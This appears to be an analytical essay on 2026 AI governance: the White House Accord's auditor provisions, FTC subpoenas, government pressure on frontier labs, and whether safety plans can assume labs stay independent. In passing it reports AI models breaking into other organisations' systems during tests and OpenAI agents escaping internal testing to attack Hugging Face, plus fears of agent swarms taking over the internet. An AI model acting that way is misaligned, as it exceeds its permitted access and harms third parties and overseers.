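Each company chooses its own auditor and so will presumably pay it, though the Accord does not say who pays. The auditor assesses whether the controls work and reports to the board committee, which must see that managers fix any problems. The Accord does not let the auditor stop a release or require it to tell the government or the public what it found, though the auditor could resign if the company ignored its findings.

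Financial auditing has a similar weakness, because listed companies also choose and pay the firms that check their accounts. But a federal regulator inspects those firms, the law sets standards for their work, and investors see their audit opinions every year. The Accord has none of these safeguards so far. It also doesn't define "independent", so a consultancy that earned most of its income from AI labs might qualify.

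The results will probably differ a lot from lab to lab. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already has to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers, so its managers can't pick a friendly one on their own. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit's board can already halt a release, and an auditor's report would give its part-time members information they may lack. The Accord adds no comparable check at a company whose founder controls the board.

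The French lawyer Eric Barbry, quoted in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), asked who would punish companies that broke the principles, and pointed out that an audit won't prevent an incident. But he thought companies could not simply ignore a voluntary code while demands for regulation were growing. Musk, who signed, described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework". Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, "almost like a constitution".

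### Why the companies signed

Zuckerberg explained that the public and customers need confidence that the technology works as intended. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), he describes the text as something "the whole industry could come to", with more to follow. Amodei also called it "a start".

The timing suggests another reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Eight days before the lunch, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada but not the United States, had called for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. A company that expects some kind of rule has good reason to write the first draft itself, as Meta did. The Accord concedes that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time".

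Companies could evidently refuse, since Microsoft and Amazon stayed out and no report suggests that the government punished them for it. Both sell the government huge amounts of computing power and software, so officials had reasons to avoid a dispute with them. Anthropic, still in court over its blacklisting by the Department of War, may not have felt as free to decline.

### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

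The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to provide information. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

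The commission is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, and that power might make the Accord easier to enforce than Barbry feared. If a company falsely tells customers that an outside auditor checks its models, the commission could treat the statement as deceptive. It has long treated broken privacy promises this way. Facebook, now Meta, paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated an earlier order over such promises.

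The same power gives labs a reason to promise less. The commission can check each published safeguard against a lab's internal documents, so labs that publish detailed safety frameworks are more exposed to accusations of misleading people than labs that say almost nothing about safety.

The inquiry also makes the White House's requests harder to turn down. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump chose to lead the FTC in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force. Nobody has shown that the FTC went easier or harder on a company because of its position on the Accord. But a lab under subpoena would hesitate to tell Ferguson's colleagues on the task force that it had changed its mind about hiring an auditor.

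### Better safety work or a say over releases?

The Accord mostly concerns safety work inside the labs. This matters because a review before release can't catch a model that escapes during internal testing, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack. The Accord's controls also apply during training and must cover hacking by the models themselves, among other dangers. An internal team with the authority to question managers might have challenged the advice to keep the tests running. Each company will decide whether to give its new team that authority.

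The June framework has given the executive branch an informal say over releases. So far officials have used this influence to ask for more caution, and people who think labs release models too quickly may not mind how officials got it. A month of testing by people with classified knowledge of foreign hacking could find dangers that a lab's own staff would miss.

But the reviewers have interests of their own. The NSA, whose director decides which models the framework covers, also breaks into foreign computer networks, and early access to a model that finds unknown software flaws would help it do so. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The memorandum also calls for the systems they adopt to be "steerable". The executive order calls for limits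 on how officials use a model under review, but any such limits are in the unpublished framework.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who spent the winter pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, is another vice chair of the task force that monitors the Accord. He therefore helps oversee promises of stricter controls at the same company. Neither the Accord nor the published part of the review scheme would stop officials from using a meeting about safeguards to ask a lab to loosen them.

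## Can a safety plan assume that labs are independent?

Plans for safe AI often include a step at which a company discovers that its model is dangerous and holds it back. The reasoning behind that step has four parts:

1. A lab promises to hold back or restrict a dangerous model.
2. Named people inside the lab have the authority to do this.
3. Nobody outside the lab can force them to act otherwise, or punish them for keeping the promise.
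4. The promise is therefore good evidence of what will happen.

### Where plans rely on independence

Planners seldom defend the assumption that no outsider can interfere with a lab, because they seldom state it. In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls the pace of AI, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write: "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others." In that passage they argue for the second claim but assume the first. They also want every lab to say publicly whether a decision to stop would hold "if competitors continued". They could also have asked whether it would hold if a defence ministry objected.

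Dario Amodei makes the same assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". He adds that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. But a government could also prevent a willing developer from holding a model back.

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a February 2026 rewrite since updated to version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "will make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to train or release as a result. The text has no clause on what they would do if a government ordered them to release a model, hand over one they had withheld, or take one offline. Anthropic does expect governments to restrict what it publishes, and it reserves the right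 to redact parts of its risk reports to comply with export controls and national security rules.

Some researchers don't expect labs to stay independent. Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that they had seen no credible account of how lightly regulated private development could last, and that they expected governments to step in as AI gained military and economic importance. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. Nine months after the paper came out, the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum.

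### How firm the promises are

Safety plans need promises like the one in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. It argued that the overall risk depends on every developer, so if a careful lab paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*.

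The new version promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could squeeze two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic will wait for a strong safety case if it has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build such a model. It will also wait if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, and it hasn't yet matched them. Neither situation is likely while several labs are close together and some are much less cautious than others. Anthropic's other plans are public goals, which it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments.

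Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now give lab promises no weight. But labs have also held back when no firm promise required it. OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August, and on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A planner would learn more from labs' actions than from their promises.

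### Did the Pentagon cause the revision?

Anthropic published the new policy on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Gizmodo found it hard not to connect the two events, although Anthropic had told the Wall Street Journal that they were unrelated. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technologies, doubted the connection and attributed the change to Anthropic's confidence in its product, according to SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*.

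The policy's content supports the denial. It covers catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, while the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were in the separate usage policy. Rewriting it therefore met none of the Department's demands, which Amodei refused two days later. The talks had been going on for months, so they could have influenced the rewrite, but no public evidence shows that they did. If Anthropic's account is right, competition was enough to make it drop its central promise without government pressure.

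### Who has the authority to stop

The argument's best supported claim is that named people can hold a model back. Anthropic names two officials, and its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve any decision that relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway. OpenAI has a committee that can halt a release.

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for an identifiable person rather than just a job title, along with a date, a number that someone else can check, and a stop that the lab has used or that independent observers have seen it test. Anthropic's November pause meets part of this standard, since it has a person, a date and a stop. OpenAI's committee falls further short, because the dates of its interventions aren't public.

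When a lab gives named people this authority, a government also knows whom to press. Hegseth summoned Amodei, who approves Anthropic's risk reports. Officials may also influence who holds the job, as Trump did when he argued for Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia. Chinese agencies can decide whether a lab's leading engineers may travel.

### Force and punishment

Recent events show that governments can compel a lab to act or punish it. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline with a letter, and Beijing undid the sale of Manus. Trump's officials stopped a US Steel plan by telephone. The Department of War couldn't make Anthropic drop its two limits, but it blacklisted the company for keeping them.

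Other companies gave in without a public dispute. By mid-February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift the safeguards that apply to ordinary users for their Pentagon work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers to get American chips. Some levers are much weaker, though. The US government has promised not to vote its Intel shares independently on ordinary questions, and no one has shown that China's 1% shares changed a decision about a model.

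Pressure for looser safeguards can make a lab break a promise to hold dangerous models back, but an order to take a model offline can't. The evidence of pressure for looser safeguards is narrower, and mostly concerns the government's own use of models. No public case shows a government forcing a lab to give the public a model that the lab wanted to withhold. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act came closest, but it was about the terms on which the military could use Claude.

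A lab can also keep a model from the public while a government uses it. According to the Cairo Review, Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release, but in June the National Security Agency was reportedly using it to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic kept its promise if the danger is misuse by criminals, but withholding the model from the public doesn't prevent officials from misusing it or stop it from getting out of control on a classified network.

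### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab keeps its promise to restrict a model 90% of the time when no government objects and 30% of the time when one presses it hard to give way. The overall chance that it keeps the promise is 90% times the chance of no pressure, plus 30% times the chance of pressure.

| Chance of government pressure | Chance that the lab keeps its promise |
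|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 42% |

Governments are most likely to pressure a lab when a model is unusually useful to an army or an intelligence agency, and such a model is also more likely to be dangerous. A lab might build an excellent record on ordinary models, where the top rows apply, and then face its most important decision where the bottom row applies. Its record would be very little evidence about the 30%.

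The odds get worse if a customer can choose among suppliers. Suppose three labs have made the same promise and the government presses all of them. If each independently has a 30% chance of holding out, the chance that all three do is 2.7%. Without pressure, the chance that all three keep the promise would be about 73%.

The result depends mostly on how labs behave under pressure, which nobody can estimate well from so few cases. A government could also raise the 90% figure by demanding caution.

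### Should a government be able to overrule a lab?

One objection, which the government raised against Anthropic, is that elected officials should outrank companies. Lab leaders partly agree. In September, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

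Who should decide a lab's priorities is a separate question from who will. If a government can overrule a lab, a planner needs to predict the government's decision as well as the lab's, and the lab's promise is poor evidence of what the government will do.

The objection also supports some uses of state power better than others. A law that applies to every lab and allows an appeal has much more of the voters' authority behind it than a private call to one chief executive. Most of the levers fall between the two, because officials use discretion that Congress gave them, sometimes decades ago and for other purposes. Someone can believe that elected governments outrank companies and still want governments to act through public rules.

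### Competition had already narrowed the choice

Another objection is that competition had taken away the labs' freedom before any government did. Their leaders came close to admitting this in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on the 12th, Amodei argued that the industry must improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, because it was helping to build its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

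Amodei wanted every lab to have outside evaluators on the inside, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He did not propose halting training. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work.

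Earlier in the year Amodei and Hassabis both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's flotation in November raised more than $81 billion, a record, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

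Some critics questioned the motives behind the September statements. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's fears hadn't been serious enough to delay the flotation. Anthropic went ahead with the flotation, but eleven days later it announced the pause on new releases. The pause is some evidence that Amodei meant what he wrote, though it doesn't show that Anthropic could sustain it if its rivals pulled far ahead.

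If competition already limits labs, government pressure is another reason to doubt their promises. Competition also complicates labs' relationship with the state. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, so a lab that wants the whole industry to slow down needs help from the same government that it may have to refuse over surveillance or weapons.

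### Are governments more careful than labs?

If governments were always more cautious than labs, planners wouldn't need labs to be independent, because government pressure would only strengthen the labs' promises. The order against Fable 5 and the conditions that California and Delaware set for OpenAI both fit this view.

President Trump responded to the September statements by blaming "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, writes that Trump said slowing down would give China an advantage, and declared on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two weeks later Trump signed the White House Accord, which asks labs for stricter internal controls but doesn't ask them to slow down.

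The administration pressed for looser limits in February and imposed a stricter one in June. These demands are easier to reconcile if officials worry about foreigners and criminals getting a dangerous capability but dislike limits on their own use of it. A planner might reasonably expect Washington to be careful about foreign access, but the evidence gives much less reason to expect the same care about military use or the speed of development.

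### The danger of concentrated power

The strongest reason to want independent labs is that a government in full control of one might use it to seize or keep power. People who have tried to take power illegally have always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, many of whom could refuse. AI agents that can plan operations, monitor opponents and run a bureaucracy would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs. Models that refuse such work, or company contracts that forbid it, would restore a little of the protection this removes. The Department of War objected to both kinds of limit.

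Barnett and Scher treat authoritarian power grabs as one of the main dangers of a US national project, in which the government would race to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. They rate the risk of permanent bad government as high in that scenario and medium under lightly regulated private development. They also think a national project would make war more likely, but would make misuse by criminals or terrorists less likely because fewer people would have the models. These ratings are the two researchers' own judgement, and they oppose both courses.

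Independence doesn't remove the danger, because a private company could abuse the same capabilities. Anthropic's policy recommends that labs with very advanced models restrict what insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with them. The danger depends more on how many people with separate interests must agree before someone can use a model for something terrible. A lab that can refuse its government adds one such group, provided that the government can also stop the lab.

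*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both labs and national governments. This would address the complaint that nobody elected the lab leaders, but at present only companies and governments could carry out the assembly's decisions.

### Orders that a lab can appeal

The Cairo Review argues that the Fable 5 dispute showed labs and officials have no settled way to resolve disagreements over a release. A better process would require officials to give written reasons, get an independent technical opinion and set an end date, and it would let a court examine the evidence. In an emergency, the government could still act within hours, as long as the review followed quickly. Courts can also be fast. Seventeen days after Anthropic sued, Judge Lin blocked the measures before her, although many of the company's customers were already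 alarmed by then.

Appeals don't help against informal requests like the one that limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launch. A law could require officials to write down any request that a named lab change a safeguard and send a copy to a congressional committee.

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace development. All five would constrain companies, and none would protect against improper pressure from officials. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. State laws could make it harder for officials to pressure labs. GovAI notes that labs' frameworks have helped to shape California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A lab with a legal duty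 to follow its own framework can tell an official that it isn't free to privately trade away a safeguard. The lab could still rewrite the framework, and Congress could override the state law.

### Publishing requests and refusals

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs keep a record of each important decision, covering the evidence, any challenges, who made the decision and whether anyone could still reverse it. A supervisor would read the full record and the public would get a summary. A record's contents could be kept secret, but never the fact that it exists.

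Technology companies already publish counts of official demands for user data. Labs could similarly report how many times officials had asked them to loosen or tighten a safeguard and how often they had agreed. Publicity has worked before. After OpenAI published its Pentagon terms, critics got the surveillance clause strengthened.

Publishing a refusal can also provoke punishment, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case. If every lab reported on the same dates in the same format, no single report would look like an attack on the administration. Chinese labs almost certainly couldn't take part, so the reports would give a one-sided picture of state pressure.

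### Evaluators inside the labs

The evaluators Amodei describes would have continuing access similar to an employee's. They would report incidents, check whether a lab follows its own safety rules, and help to assess training as well as finished models. He gives METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, as an example, and compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

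Karpf objects that bank supervisors work because the government can impose serious penalties. Rosenbacke and colleagues agree that outside evaluators can currently inspect and warn but can't stop anything. They want a later contract, and eventually a law, to give an independent supervisor the power to halt a system.

Even without that power, an evaluator could notice that a lab had quietly dropped a safeguard. But secrecy would make the change hardest to expose if a government was responsible. Under the February version of Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers can criticise the company freely in public but must not disclose national security matters. If officials demanded a change in a classified contract, the reviewers might see it but be unable to mention it. They would need a lawful way to report it, perhaps to an inspector general or a congressional committee whose members have clearance.

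### Safeguards for a government-run project

If the state took over frontier development, the lab's promises would no longer matter much and the state project's rules would have to replace them. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't recommend such a project but sets out how to make one safer. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject major steps, such as training a new model or giving an AI system wider permissions. Both leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage.

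Staff would report a dangerous capability well before it reached the level that requires a pause. Reports could travel through a channel like CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case without naming them, and the project would have to resolve the complaint. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, and another would prepare for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.

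The board is the most important of these safeguards and probably the hardest to protect. A president who could dismiss its members or classify its objections would face little more resistance than Hegseth would have faced if Anthropic had given in. Congress would have to restrict both powers before the project started, because afterwards the president would have the models and a strong argument for not slowing down. Staff would also have fewer options. An engineer who objects to a lab's military contract can now resign and join a competitor, but under the project there might be no competitor to join.
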